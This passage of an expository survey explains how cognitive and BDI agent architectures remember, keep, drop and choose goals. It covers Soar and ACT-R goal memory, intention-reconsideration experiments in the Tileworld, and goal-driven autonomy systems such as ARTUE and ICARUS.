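Experience outside the experiments also gives the method some support. By 2003, Soar's standard release had included it for more than three years. Wray and Laird write, without giving figures, that users had found agents cheaper to develop. They also write that interruptions had not caused problems in several recent agents. Soar still uses the method.

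## Should an agent's memory for its goals be perfect?

Soar drops a subgoal when the facts behind it change, but a goal that stays on the stack never fades. An agent can spend an hour on a subgoal and return to find the goal above it intact. ACT-R's stack was equally reliable. This reliability suits engineers, but it is awkward for anyone who uses these architectures to model people, because people often walk into a room and forget why they came.

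### Why the stack never forgot

Altmann and Trafton explain in *Memory for goals* (2002) that perfect goal memory began as a simplification. Early researchers wanted to know how people break a problem into parts, so they assumed that a goal would be available when needed and left the study of memory for later. In Soar, an item is either in working memory or it isn't, and the goal stack is part of working memory. In ACT*, an ancestor of ACT-R, goals stayed active without rehearsal, and each subgoal pointed back to the goal it served. Both designs let researchers simulate complicated problem solving without a full theory of memory.

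ACT-R's own developers, Anderson and Christian Lebiere, wrote in 1998 that they were not "particularly sanguine" about a stack that kept every goal perfectly in order. Some other psychologists were less cautious and cited the special status of goals in ACT to support claims about real minds, such as the claim that people must actively suppress a goal to stop pursuing it.

Altmann and Trafton (1999), in *Memory for Goals*, had already argued that the stack was a poor theory of human memory. A person with a stack would never forget a goal, would always return to the most recent unfinished one, and would remember goals without effort. But people set out on errands and forget the purpose halfway, and people doing arithmetic choose their next goal in ways that vary from person to person. People's errors in choosing goals also vary with their working-memory capacity, which suggests that remembering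 goals takes effort.

The goal stack also has trouble explaining why people leave the original in the photocopier. Making copies is the top-level goal, so it should leave the stack last, when nothing remains to be done. But people still have to retrieve the original, and they forget often enough that psychologists have a name for the mistake, postcompletion error.

### Goals as ordinary memories

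Altmann and Trafton's alternative, the goal-activation model, treats goals like any other memory in ACT-R. Each has an activation, a number that reflects how easily the person can retrieve it, and the most active goal directs behaviour. In their simplified version of ACT-R's formula, the activation is

m = ln(n / √T)

where *n* is the number of times the person has retrieved the goal and *T* is the time since they formed it. Activation rises quickly while someone rehearses a goal and falls slowly once they turn to something else. It also fluctuates at random, so an old goal occasionally beats the right one.

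Suppose each retrieval takes a tenth of a second and *T* is in tenths of a second. Someone forms a goal and rehearses it for 1.5 seconds, which gives 15 retrievals and an activation of ln(15/√15), or 1.35. If they then work on the task without retrieving the goal again, its activation seven seconds after they formed it is ln(15/√70), or 0.58. Once the activation falls below 0, they can't normally retrieve the goal without a reminder.

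The new goal also has to compete with old ones, which fade but don't disappear. Altmann and Trafton call the expected activation of the strongest old goal the interference level. More rehearsal makes a goal last longer, but it also makes that goal a stronger competitor after the person has finished with it. With a new goal every seven seconds and a typical amount of noise, their formula for the interference level comes to about ln(*n*) − 2, which gives these figures:

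| Rehearsal of each goal | Activation just after rehearsal | Interference level | Time until activation falls to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 0.80 | −0.39 | 2.5 seconds |
| 1.5 seconds | 1.35 | 0.71 | 22.5 seconds |
| 3 seconds | 1.70 | 1.40 | 90 seconds |

With half a second of rehearsal, the new goal is much more active than the old ones but fades long before the next goal arrives. With three seconds, it lasts a minute and a half, but its activation is only 0.3 above that of its strongest competitor, so the person is more likely to retrieve the wrong goal. Altmann and Trafton conclude that one to two seconds is about right at this pace.

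A suspended goal is less active than newer goals, so to return to it a person needs a cue, something they associate with the goal that makes it more active. They must have attended to the cue and the goal together before putting the goal aside, so a cue first noticed afterwards doesn't help. When a telephone rings, for example, they have a few seconds to form this link before the conversation starts. In one experiment that supports this part of the theory, people who had an eight-second warning of an interruption resumed their task faster than people who had none.

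### The Tower of Hanoi

Anderson and Lebiere had suggested that the Tower of Hanoi might expose problems with perfect goal memory, because it needs an unusually deep set of goals. The player moves a pile of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. To move disk 4 to peg C, the player may first have to move disk 3 to peg B, which requires moving disk 2 to C, which requires moving disk 1 to B. A stack returns these goals in the order the moves must be made.

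Altmann and Trafton's simulation had to recover the order of its goals from the puzzle. After each move, it usually looked at the disk just uncovered and tried to retrieve where that disk should go. The simulation didn't delete goals it had achieved, so it sometimes retrieved an old one. It therefore needed a rule to detect when a disk was already in the right place and try the next larger disk instead.

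They compared this simulation with Anderson and Lebiere's stack-based model, using data Anderson and colleagues had already collected from people. The average numbers of moves were as follows.

| | Four disks | Five disks |
|---|---|---|
| Stack model (the fewest moves possible) | 15 | 31 |
| People | 19.2 | 53.5 |
| Forgetting model, 1999 version | 18.0 | 50.4 |

The 2002 version of the forgetting model gave almost the same results, 17.7 and 50.6.

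Both models fitted the time people took over each move equally well, accounting for 99 per cent of the variation with four disks and 95 per cent with five. But those times came only from trials that people solved in the fewest possible moves. People's memory had mostly worked well on these trials, which made them an easy test for a model with perfect memory.

The errors are better evidence than the times, because Altmann and Trafton fitted the 2002 model to the times and then left it unchanged to predict the number of moves. They emphasise that the predictions were within 10 per cent of the human averages, but this measure is generous because any solution needs most of those moves. The 1999 model made 3.0 extra moves with four disks, compared with 4.2 for people, and 19.4 with five disks, compared with 22.5. These figures are about 29 and 14 per cent too low, but they are closer than those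 of the stack model, which predicted no extra moves.

Altmann and Trafton also tested whether the model needed its memory for goals by disabling goal retrieval. The model then had to plan again from the largest misplaced disk whenever its rules of thumb didn't supply a move. Its fit to the five-disk times fell from 95 per cent to 52 per cent. The four-disk times changed much less, so they are weak evidence about memory.

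All of this rests on one puzzle, and Altmann and Trafton had no direct evidence that people used the disks as cues. The results are also stronger evidence against perfect memory than against last-in, first-out order. Anderson and Scott Douglass built another model of the puzzle in which goals decayed but each subgoal still pointed back to its parent. People in their study were slower to retrieve older goals and more likely to forget them, as expected from that model.

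### Interruptions and forgotten last steps

Hodgetts and Jones, in *Interruption of the Tower of London Task*, tested this more independently with a related puzzle. They interrupted 20 students halfway through a planned series of moves to have them fill in a short mood checklist. The next move took 2.65 seconds without an interruption, about 5 seconds after a 6-second interruption, and about 6 seconds after an 18-second one. If people had a perfect stack, the length of the interruption should not have affected how quickly they retrieved the goal.

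Some of their other results fit the theory less well. In a second experiment, people took 4.1 seconds to resume after a mood checklist but 5.1 after a reasoning problem, although the two interruptions lasted about the same time. Decay alone can't explain the difference. Altmann and Trafton's model allows for interference from the extra goals in a harder task, but Hodgetts and Jones thought it needed more detail to account for the result. Interruptions also made people slower without making them reliably less accurate, so people had usually not lost the goal for good.

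People are also sometimes slower to return to a task they have just left than to one they left earlier. This contradicts the model more directly, because the more recent goal should have decayed less. Altmann and Trafton acknowledge that their model can't explain this, but a stack can't either.

The goal-activation model does better with postcompletion errors. Michael Byrne and Susan Bovair had proposed that a main goal keeps its remaining steps active until the person achieves it. For example, a driver filling a car with petrol is helped to remember the cap only until the tank is full. Altmann and Trafton add that people should normally forget the last step, and that they usually remember it because the step before has become a cue for it. Machine design can also help. If a cash machine returns the card before it gives out the money, the customer can't take the money and forget the card.

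### From a stack to a single goal

Altmann and Trafton proposed limiting the stack to two elements in both ACT-R and Soar, rather than removing it. This would stop programmers from using it to store a task's goals while keeping it for attention and learning.

In ACT-R at the time, the goal on top of the stack supplied a fixed amount of activation, divided among the items it contained. If the goal held details of the last move as well as the disk used as a retrieval cue, the disk received only part of the activation. The simulation therefore pushed a temporary subgoal containing only the disk, retrieved the relevant memory and removed the subgoal. This needed only two levels of the stack. Learning a new rule also requires at most two, one for the situation before a change and one for the situation after it.

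The proposal was much stricter than Soar's depth limit and would have ruled out the deep goal stacks of agents such as TacAir-Soar's pilots. Their programmers would have had to keep most of those goals in ordinary working memory and write rules for choosing between them.

ACT-R went further and replaced the stack with a goal buffer, a store that holds one unit of information at a time. *An Integrated Theory of the Mind* (Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, 2004) describes this version. The buffer keeps track of the current intention and any partial results, such as the sum of one column in an addition. If the agent switches to another goal, it later has to retrieve the old one from long-term memory, and the retrieval may fail.

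Even a single goal buffer may be too simple a model of the brain. In a brain-imaging study with the Tower of Hanoi, activity in three regions increased with the number of subgoals people had to set. Anderson and colleagues wrote that researchers were still debating whether ACT-R should have a single goal structure. A later version of ACT-R separated the goal that controls the agent's actions from the working information about the problem.

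### Several goals without a scheduler

A single goal buffer makes it hard to explain how someone can drive and talk at the same time. One answer is a central scheduler that decides which task goes next, but it would have to handle new combinations of tasks, because a person who has practised washing dishes and mental arithmetic separately can do both together at the first attempt. An earlier research group tried two versions of a general scheduler on a tracking task, and neither matched human behaviour as well as a scheduler written for that task.

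In *Threaded Cognition* (2008), Salvucci and Taatgen proposed that people don't need a scheduler to pursue several goals at once. Each active goal produces its own thread of processing, and the threads share the mind's resources, such as vision, memory and control of the hands. They compare this to a cook preparing fish, pasta and a cake. The fish can bake while the pasta boils, but the cake has to wait for the oven, and the cook can attend to only one dish at a time. In the theory, the cook corresponds to the part of ACT-R that applies rules, about one every 50 milliseconds. A thread may use any free resource but must release it as soon as it has finished with it.

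Active goals in threaded cognition don't decay, which seems to conflict with the goal-activation model. In *Toward a Unified Theory of the Multitasking Continuum*, Salvucci, Taatgen and Borst combine the two using a distinction from later ACT-R between a goal and its working information. Several control goals can stay active together, but the mind can hold the working information for only one problem at a time. When people switch between two tasks that both need such information, they must store one set in memory and retrieve it later, which makes them slower and more likely to make mistakes.

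This resembles the pool of goals that some Soar programmers use. Both have the weakness that they divide the agent's resources among tasks without checking whether the tasks are compatible.

### Should an engineer copy human forgetting?

Forgetting is realistic in a model of people, but the Tower of Hanoi results make a good case against it in an agent built to do a job. The model with the less realistic memory solved every problem in the fewest possible moves, while the forgetting model needed over 60 per cent more moves with five disks. Cooper's arithmetic model also wasted time repeating subgoals whose results it had lost. A computer can store a few hundred goals in very little memory, and losing one can be dangerous. Altmann and Trafton point out that in aviation, lives can depend on resuming a task at the right step.

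In a 1999 chapter, Richard Young and Richard Lewis defended Soar's unbounded working memory. They considered what memory has to do for an agent more important than how much it can hold, and saw no need to build a general capacity limit into the architecture. But Soar was compatible with narrower limits. They discussed one that allowed at most two items of the same type, which could explain why people struggle with certain sentences and reduce the computation needed to match rules. On this view, a limit is justified only if it explains something or makes the system work better.

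The best argument for forgetting is that an old goal may no longer deserve attention. Altmann and Trafton suggest that decay keeps people from persisting with a goal too long by forcing them to reconsider what they are doing. Anderson and colleagues based ACT-R's activation formula on evidence that the pattern of an item's past use predicts how likely someone is to need it again. An agent with thousands of stored goals could use the same estimate to decide which to consider first, instead of checking them all.

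However, the Tower of Hanoi experiment didn't test whether forgetting has this benefit, since the final goal never changed and any lapse could only slow the agent down. An agent can also get most of the benefit by keeping a complete record of its goals and using activation only to choose which to examine. Letting goals decay until they are lost would be a crude way to remove outdated ones, because decay depends on time and use, not importance. A robot that had to close a gas valve at the end of a long job might lose that goal first because it had not needed it yet.

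## When should an agent keep a goal and when should it drop it?

The designers of BDI agents wanted explicit rules instead of letting goals fade, so that an agent would keep an intention only while it had a reason to. These rules were fairly easy to state, but deciding how often to apply them was harder, because checking an intention takes time that the agent could spend acting on it.

### Plans as a limit on deliberation

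In classical decision theory, an agent compares every available action and picks the one with the highest expected value. If anything changes, it compares them again. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, objected that a real agent needs time to make the comparison. The longer it deliberates, the more likely the world is to change and make its assumptions out of date before it finishes.

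Their solution, which draws on Bratman's earlier philosophical work, is to let existing plans limit what the agent thinks about. Someone who has decided to go to a meeting this afternoon doesn't keep asking how best to spend the afternoon. She works out how to get there, ignores options that would make her miss it, and makes her other plans assuming she will be there.

Plans can be partial. A person may decide to buy a book and work out later how to pay for it. If she plans to spend all her cash at lunch, she can't also plan to buy the book with cash, but she can still plan to buy it.

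Plans save an agent effort only if it doesn't constantly reconsider them. But it makes them with incomplete information, so it must sometimes reopen them. Bratman and colleagues proposed a filter for new options. The agent deliberates about options that fit its existing plans and ignores those that conflict, unless they meet an override condition chosen by the designer. They call an agent cautious when a conflicting option makes it reconsider its plans, and bold when it keeps to them.

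They illustrate this with a robot that has brought a new picture tube to repair a computer display.

| What the robot finds | Does it reconsider? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast down | Yes | It turns the contrast up and saves a tube, so caution pays |
| It could repair the old tube | Yes | Repair is slightly better, but not by enough to justify the time spent deciding |
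| It could repair the old tube, but the tube would soon fail again | Yes | It keeps its plan, so it has wasted the time |
| There is a spare tube on site, worse than its own | No | Boldness pays |
| The spare is slightly better, and comparing them would be easy | No | Boldness doesn't pay |
| The spare is slightly better, but comparing them would delay important work | No | Boldness pays |

No filter can get every such case right. To deliberate only when doing so would lead to a worthwhile change of plan, the robot would have to know the outcome beforehand, and then it could switch plans without deliberating. The designer has to settle for conditions that work well overall. If tubes are expensive, the robot should probably reconsider whenever it discovers a cheaper repair, even though it will occasionally waste time on a tube that is about to fail.

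### The BDI cycle

Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, set out the basic loop of a BDI agent. Suppose that a household robot's owner has asked it to fetch a blue cup. In each cycle, the robot does the following:

1. It takes in new sensor data and updates its beliefs, for example that the cup is on the kitchen table.
2. It decides whether to reconsider its intentions. If not, it goes straight to step 5.
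3. It generates options, such as fetching the cup or recharging its battery.
4. It chooses which options to intend, and makes a new plan if the old one no longer suits its intentions.
5. It carries out the next step of its plan.

Step 2 must take much less computation than steps 3 and 4, or it saves nothing. Ideally, it triggers deliberation only when deliberating would change the robot's intentions.

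Rao and Georgeff (1995) describe a slightly different version in *BDI Agents*. At the end of every cycle, their agent drops the intentions it has achieved and those it can no longer achieve. ReAct, an influential design for language-model agents, has a similar loop, but Wray, Kirk and Laird (2025) point out in *Applying Cognitive Design Patterns to General LLM Agents* that it has no step where the agent explicitly commits to anything.

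### Three rules for keeping an intention

In *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, Cohen and Levesque (1990) defined commitment by when an agent can drop a goal. An agent has a persistent goal if it wants something it believes has not yet been achieved, and will keep wanting it until it believes that the goal has been achieved or never will be. They called such an agent fanatical. In a weaker form of commitment, the agent may also drop the goal if it believes that some other condition, such as its owner still wanting the result, no longer holds.

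Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, treated intentions as separate from beliefs and goals, and defined three rules of commitment. If φ stands for what the agent intends to bring about, the rules are roughly as follows:

- Blind: keep the intention until BEL(φ), meaning that the agent believes it has achieved φ.
- Single-minded: keep it until BEL(φ) or not BEL(φ is possible).
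- Open-minded: keep it until BEL(φ) or not GOAL(φ is possible), meaning that φ is no longer among the agent's goals.

The table applies each rule to the intention of bringing the owner the cup, taking each event separately.

| Event | Blind | Single-minded | Open-minded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone moves the cup to another room | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
| Someone breaks the cup | Keeps | Drops | Drops |
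| The owner no longer wants the cup | Keeps | Keeps | Drops |

When someone moves the cup, all three robots keep the intention to get it because they could still find it. But a robot may also have a more specific intention, to pick up the cup from the kitchen table. A single-minded robot drops this intention once it believes the cup is no longer there, and looks for another way to get it. A blindly committed robot keeps trying to pick up the cup from the table.

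The open-minded robot gives up on the broken cup because, in Rao and Georgeff's logic, an agent cannot have a goal it believes is impossible. If all three events happen to the same cup in turn, only the blind robot is still looking for it at the end.

These rules depend on what the robot believes, so if the cup breaks behind a closed door, all three robots will still set off to fetch it. An open-minded robot can respond to its owner's change of mind only if it finds out about the change and its designer has made the goal depend on what the owner wants.

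An agent can also follow one rule for its ends and another for its means. Rao and Georgeff thought it particularly interesting to combine open-minded commitment to ends with single-minded commitment to means. Such a robot would stop fetching the cup if its owner no longer wanted it, but wouldn't keep comparing routes to the kitchen.

Commitment to a goal should not extend to its side effects. In one of their examples, a patient intends to have a tooth filled and believes that this always hurts, but doesn't intend to be in pain. Their logic allows for this. A patient who was also committed to the pain might have a reason to refuse an anaesthetic.

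### What the rules guarantee

Rao and Georgeff proved several theorems about agents that follow these rules, but the results are weaker than they may appear. They assumed that no agent keeps an intention forever. A blindly committed agent can stop only when it believes it has succeeded, so under this assumption it will eventually believe that. If the cup is broken, the belief is false. To prove that the agent really succeeds, they had to assume that its beliefs are true, including those about the future, and they admitted that real agents often can't meet this standard.

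They also noticed that these proofs would hold even for an agent that never acted on its intentions, so they added a theorem about a single-minded agent that does only what it intends and, after each step, still believes it can succeed. Such an agent will eventually believe it has achieved its goal. They considered this a reasonable description of an agent in a world without surprises, but the rules for dropping intentions matter most when there are surprises, such as a missing cup.

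The last theorem does help with the Little Nell problem. A hero plans to rescue Nell from a railway track, concludes that she will be safe, and drops the plan because he thinks she no longer needs rescuing. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, the hero can work out that Nell may not be safe if he stops acting on his intention.

### Bold and cautious agents in the Tileworld

The three rules specify when an agent should drop an intention, but not how often it should check. *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990) describes a simulated world that Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette built to study such questions. A robot on a grid pushes tiles into holes and avoids obstacles, while objects appear and disappear at a rate the experimenter controls.

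Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simplified version to compare degrees of commitment. They measured an agent's effectiveness by dividing its score by the highest score it could have achieved. They varied how fast the world runs compared with the agent and how long the agent takes to make a plan.

Schut and Wooldridge later ran similar experiments in which an agent only had to reach a hole to score. A new hole appeared every 60 to 240 ticks of the world's clock and lasted for 240 to 960 ticks. On average, a hole appeared every 150 ticks and lasted 600, so the grid usually had about four holes. The world's rate of change determined how much time the agent had to reach them.

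| Rate of change | Average life of a hole, in agent steps | Average gap between new holes, in agent steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 150 |
| 28 | 21 | 5.4 |
| 80 | 7.5 | 1.9 |

In these experiments, a bold agent finished its current plan before making another, while a cautious agent replanned before every step. Kinny and Georgeff found that bold agents did better in slowly changing worlds, where their plans usually stayed valid. Cautious agents could do better in rapidly changing worlds if planning was quick, because they noticed sooner when a hole disappeared or a better one appeared.

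Planning time delays a cautious agent much more than a bold one. If a hole is *d* steps away and each plan takes *p* steps to make, a bold agent needs *d* + *p* steps to reach it, while a cautious agent needs *d*(1 + *p*). For a hole 10 steps away and a planning time of 4 steps, the bold agent needs 14 steps and the cautious one needs 50. At a rate of 28, the average hole would disappear after 21 steps, long before the cautious agent arrived.

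Schut and Wooldridge found that when planning took no time, the bold agent did better until the rate of world change reached about 28, above which the cautious agent did better. When each plan took four steps, the cautious agent's performance fell the most.

The bold agent's advantage is odd when planning took no time, since checking then didn't delay the cautious agent. Schut and Wooldridge offer only the intuition that an agent should stick to its plan in a stable world. Perhaps the cautious agent kept switching to closer holes and took many steps toward holes it never reached.

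Kinny and Georgeff also tried agents that stuck to their plans unless certain events happened. A bold agent did better if it stopped and replanned when its target hole disappeared. This avoids much of the waste in the other two approaches because the agent neither plans at every step nor walks to a hole that no longer exists. Rao and Georgeff later cited these experiments to support reconsidering only after significant changes, on the assumption that the agent can detect such changes immediately.

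### A test in a richer version

Pollack repeated the comparison in a more complicated Tileworld. The robot now needed fuel, could build stockpiles of tiles as well as fill holes, and scored more if a tile's shape matched the hole. *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* reports 51 trials for each combination of 14 levels of commitment and 11 rates of change, or 7,854 trials in all.

The most committed agent, which seldom reconsidered before finishing a plan, scored higher on average than the least committed at all 11 rates. The differences were not enormous, but they were statistically significant at all but the slowest and fastest rates. In the slowest world, scores varied too much for a clear result, and in the fastest, both agents failed at nearly everything. Beyond a certain point, making an agent more committed didn't improve its score.

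The advantage of commitment grew as the world sped up, then shrank. Pollack attributes this to two competing effects. In a faster world, more new options appear and the agent has less time to consider them, so it gains more by ignoring them. But it also completes a smaller share of its tasks, which makes each missed opportunity a greater loss.

In Pollack's experiment, the least committed agent never overtook the most committed one, though it did in Schut and Wooldridge's test when planning took no time. This may be because deliberation always took time in Pollack's experiment. The two studies suggest that frequent reconsideration helps only when it takes very little time, and even then mainly in a world that changes quickly.

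### How often should an agent check?

A simple calculation makes the trade-off clearer. Suppose each check takes *c* steps, the agent checks after every *k* steps of work, and a goal remains worthwhile for *T* steps on average. If *k* is much smaller than *T*, the goal will on average have been pointless for *k*/2 steps when the agent finds out. For each step of work, the agent therefore loses about

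c/k + k/(2T)

steps. The first term is the cost of checking and the second is the cost of persisting in error. The total is lowest when the agent checks every √(2*cT*) steps. If a check takes 4 steps and a goal lasts 600 on average, the agent should check about every 69 steps. If goals last only 150 steps, it should check about every 35, so a world that changes four times as fast calls for checks twice as often.

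This leaves out better opportunities that a check might reveal. It also assumes that every wasted step does equal harm. That is reasonable for a robot crossing a grid, but not for one pouring boiling water into a cup that is no longer there. The pouring robot should check for the cup just before it pours, however recently it last checked.

The designer also has to know how fast the world changes. Bratman and colleagues suggested that an agent might adjust its own filter, becoming bolder if it spent too much time on fruitless deliberation and more cautious if it missed too many opportunities. Schut and Wooldridge developed a different way for an agent to set its own level of commitment.

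### Letting the agent choose

Their method treats deliberation as one more action the agent can choose, an idea they took from Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald. The value of deliberating is the expected improvement in the agent's next action, minus what the agent loses by taking the time to deliberate. The agent deliberates if this value is higher than the value of carrying on.

In the Tileworld, they replaced this with a rough rule. The agent continues towards its target as long as

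distance to target < average distance to a point on the grid / estimated number of new holes

The agent can't see when a new hole appears, but it knows how often they appear on average, so it estimates how many have appeared since it last deliberated.

Suppose planning takes no time, the average distance is 10, and the agent has just chosen a hole 10 steps away. At a rate of 80, a new hole appears about every 1.9 steps. After two steps, the chosen hole is 8 steps away and the right-hand side is about 9.4, so the agent continues. After three steps, the hole is 7 steps away and the right-hand side is about 6.3, so the agent reconsiders. At a rate of 28, the same agent would reach the hole without reconsidering.

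When planning took no time, this adaptive agent did better than both the bold and the cautious agent at every rate of change. As planning took longer, its effectiveness became almost the same as the bold agent's. Schut and Wooldridge still considered it the better agent because it made far fewer moves. That would matter for a robot with a limited battery, but moves didn't count towards the score.

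The adaptive agent also became less committed as planning took longer. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more can change while the agent is planning, so it needs to replan sooner. But the calculation above implies the opposite, since an agent should check less often if each check takes longer. Their general formula includes the time spent deliberating, but the rule they used in the Tileworld leaves it out. This omission may partly explain why the adaptive agent lost its lead when planning was slow.

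Another limitation they acknowledge is that they told the agent how often holes appeared and kept that rate constant. A robot in an ordinary house would have to estimate how often people move cups, and the rate might change during a party. They planned to have later agents learn such patterns from experience.

### A simple world and simpler rules

The Tileworld is nothing like an airport or a battlefield, which is an obvious objection to these experiments. Pollack calls it highly artificial and says this was deliberate, because a realistic world would have made it harder to isolate the effect of commitment. Pollack also concedes that agents in the original version had very little to deliberate about, since every goal was to fill a hole. This could make reconsideration look less useful than it is, and is one reason for the later additions.

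Effectiveness is also an average over many small goals, and an agent that abandons one hole can go to another. It is therefore a poor guide to tasks in which a single mistake is disastrous or a half-finished job is dangerous. The finding that the best level of commitment depends on how fast the world changes and how long planning takes probably applies more widely, because the reasons for it don't depend on tiles or holes. But a figure such as 28 applies only to that grid.

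A second objection is that working BDI systems were much simpler than the theory. Rao and Georgeff admitted in 1995 that their idealised agent was not practical because it relied on logical proofs that no computer could be guaranteed to complete. The Procedural Reasoning System and its successor, dMARS, stored only simple facts about the present and chose from ready-made plans. Programmers could control an agent's commitment by specifying which changes to its intentions it would notice when it next looked for options.

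A simple rule can still be useful. OASIS, an air-traffic system then on trial at Sydney airport, calculated the best order in which to land incoming aircraft. One of its agents was single-mindedly committed to this order, meaning that it kept to it until it believed that all the aircraft had landed, or no longer believed that the next one could arrive at its assigned time. Under classical decision theory, any change in the wind would have required the agent to recalculate the whole sequence. OASIS shows that engineers could use the rule, but Rao and Georgeff don't compare the two approaches, so they don't establish whether it improved landings.

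Choosing which events should trigger reconsideration is still hard. An agent can monitor the facts its plan depends on, as RETSINA did, but Schut and Wooldridge point out that which facts to monitor depends heavily on the task. In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, Cariani argues that existing rules are either too specific to one task or take too much computation, and proposes a trigger that would take almost no computation to check.

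## What happened when agents chose their own top-level goals?

Commitment rules specify when an agent should drop a goal, but not which goal should replace it. An agent controlling a cargo ship may give up a delivery because of a storm, but it still needs a goal for dealing with the storm. From about 2010, David Aha and colleagues at the US Naval Research Laboratory built agents that could form such goals themselves, an approach they called goal-driven autonomy. These agents treat a surprise as a possible reason to adopt a new goal.

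Aha (2018), in *Goal Reasoning*, explains that goal-driven autonomy is worth using when a human operator isn't always available to supply new goals and the designer can't specify the right goal for every situation in advance. An underwater vehicle, for example, may be out of contact for weeks.

### From a surprise to a new goal

The first such agent was ARTUE (Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events), which Molineaux, Klenk and Aha (2010), in *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation*, tested in a simulator for training naval officers. In the Iceberg scenario, ARTUE's ship has to deliver cargo. Then lightning strikes an iceberg, a severe storm arises and another ship starts to sink. ARTUE receives no new orders, so it has to work out for itself that the cargo can wait:

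1. The planner produces a series of actions for delivering the cargo, together with the facts it expects to be true after each action.
2. After each action, ARTUE compares those facts with what it observes. Signs of a storm are among the observed facts but not the expected ones, so ARTUE registers a discrepancy.
3. ARTUE looks for a cause that would explain the discrepancy, such as an approaching storm.
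4. Rules called principles link situations to goals. One of them responds to signs of a storm by creating the goal of having the ship in shelter. It also gives the goal an intensity, a number for its importance.
5. ARTUE adds this goal to those it already has and selects the most intense. Shelter outranks the cargo, so the planner now works out how to reach shelter.

The same steps can later produce the goal of rescuing the other ship's crew, and ARTUE can return to the cargo afterwards.

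Soar sets a subgoal only at an impasse, but ARTUE also checks whether its last action turned out as expected. It can therefore react to some mistakes that would not cause an impasse, even when its plan still specifies a next action. Because it compares outcomes with the planner's expectations, it does not count a bad outcome as a discrepancy if the planner expected it.

### How well ARTUE did

Molineaux and colleagues used two scenarios besides Iceberg. In Scouting, the ship identifies nearby vessels until a hidden submarine attacks. In SubHunt, it has to destroy a submarine and sweep the mines the submarine lays. They also tested versions of ARTUE with parts removed and concluded that every part was necessary.

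The same researchers published further tests in 2013, using a strategy game as well as the naval simulator. According to *Goal Reasoning as Multilevel Planning* (Paredes and Ruml, 2017), the agent that could form new goals did better than both an agent that planned once and one that kept making new plans for its original goal. The second comparison is more informative, because the replanning agent could also respond to trouble. However, the best responses in these scenarios depended on things the agent couldn't see at the start. The results are good evidence that forming new goals helps in situations like these, but weaker evidence that ARTUE's way of forming them is best.

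Experts wrote ARTUE's principles, so it had no suitable goal for a situation they hadn't foreseen. In *Active and Interactive Discovery of Goal Selection Knowledge*, Powell, Molineaux and Aha (2011) built T-ARTUE, a version that learned its principles from a teacher. When T-ARTUE was unsure, it asked which goal to pursue or proposed a general rule for the teacher to confirm. The teacher could also criticise its choices after each trial.

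In the tests, a program played the teacher. T-ARTUE reached 90 per cent of ARTUE's performance after 5 trials in SubHunt and 15 in Iceberg. Over the full 30 trials, it asked an average of 26.9 questions in SubHunt and 11.2 in Iceberg. Reducing criticism mostly just slowed learning, but removing it altogether could lead to catastrophic failure. T-ARTUE would make a wrong assumption early on and never correct it through its own questions.

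Powell and colleagues also describe less dramatic errors. T-ARTUE might seek shelter partly because a helicopter happened to be in the same position as during an earlier storm. It might also rescue a ship and then fail to recognise that it had achieved the goal and should head for port.

### Underwater and in simulated combat

Aha's group later put a version of ARTUE in a small underwater vehicle in Chesapeake Bay. The vehicle had to survey an area and return while a simulated surface vessel passed by. ARTUE did not expect the vessel's engine noise, but when it detected only that, it attributed the noise to a nearby vessel and carried on. If the vessel also sent out sonar pings, ARTUE concluded that it was hostile and formed the goal of retreating to a safe point. It resumed the survey when the pinging stopped.

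The agent responded correctly in all 25 simulated trials and all 6 trials in the water, but the researchers had decided beforehand that retreat was the correct response to pings. The bay was also calm, and the other vessel existed only in software. The trials are best read as showing that the method can run on a real vehicle's limited computer.

A more demanding test used the Tactical Battle Manager, an agent that controls pilotless aircraft in long-range air combat. It monitored seven kinds of discrepancy, including incoming missiles, low fuel and the chance to attack a better target. In each of 200 simulated battles, it controlled four aircraft against four others. A battle ended after 20 minutes if neither side had destroyed the other.

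| Opponent | Battles won | Battles lost | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIPR, an agent designed with help from former fighter pilots | 165 | 5 | 30 |
| The same agent with its main components simplified | 127 | 50 | 23 |

Aha describes the result against RIPR as a 3,200 per cent improvement. That is the difference between wins and losses divided by losses, (165 − 5)/5, and it is so high partly because there were only five losses. By the same measure, the full agent outperformed its simplified versions by 58 to 154 per cent. Replacing a component with a simpler one is a fairer test than removing it. Still, the agent also predicted its opponents' behaviour and used tactics supplied by experts, so its ability to change goals can explain only part of its success against RIPR.

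### Goals that come and go in ICARUS

ICARUS agents originally kept the same top-level goals for as long as they ran, as if "a godly entity" had supplied them. The phrase comes from Choi, in *Nomination and Prioritization of Goals in a Cognitive Architecture*, which describes a way for the goals to change with the situation. The programmer stores general goals in long-term memory, each with a default priority and the conditions that make it relevant. A simulated driver had these three:

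| Goal | Relevant when | Default priority |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and stay clear of a pedestrian | A pedestrian is ahead | 10 |
| Get clear of a car | A car is ahead | 5 |
| Cruise in lane | Always | 1 |

In every cycle, ICARUS nominates each goal whose conditions match its beliefs, even if nothing surprising has happened. If three pedestrians step into the road, it creates three goals, whereas the older version could consider only one pedestrian at a time. Each goal disappears when its pedestrian is out of the way.

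ICARUS then ranks the goals by multiplying each default priority by how well the goal's conditions match, on a scale from 0 to 1. Choi demonstrates this with an ambulance. Its goal of obeying traffic signals has a default priority of 2 and applies when there is no emergency. If *e* is the level of emergency from 0 to 10, the goal's priority is

2 × (1 − e/10)

The priority of obeying signals falls below the priority of cruising, which is 1, when the emergency level *e* is greater than 5. In Choi's example, an ambulance is waiting at a red light when the emergency level rises to 8. The priority of obeying signals drops to 0.4, and the ambulance drives on. By the next junction, the level has fallen to 3 and the priority is back up to 1.4, so the ambulance obeys the signals again.

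The calculation doesn't include whether a lorry is crossing the junction, so the programmer would have to cover that with another goal or a more careful driving skill. Choi gives no scores, arguing that numerical measures would not represent this kind of ability well. The evidence therefore shows that the method can produce the intended behaviour with a simpler program, but not that it drives safely.

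### Letting only some motives through

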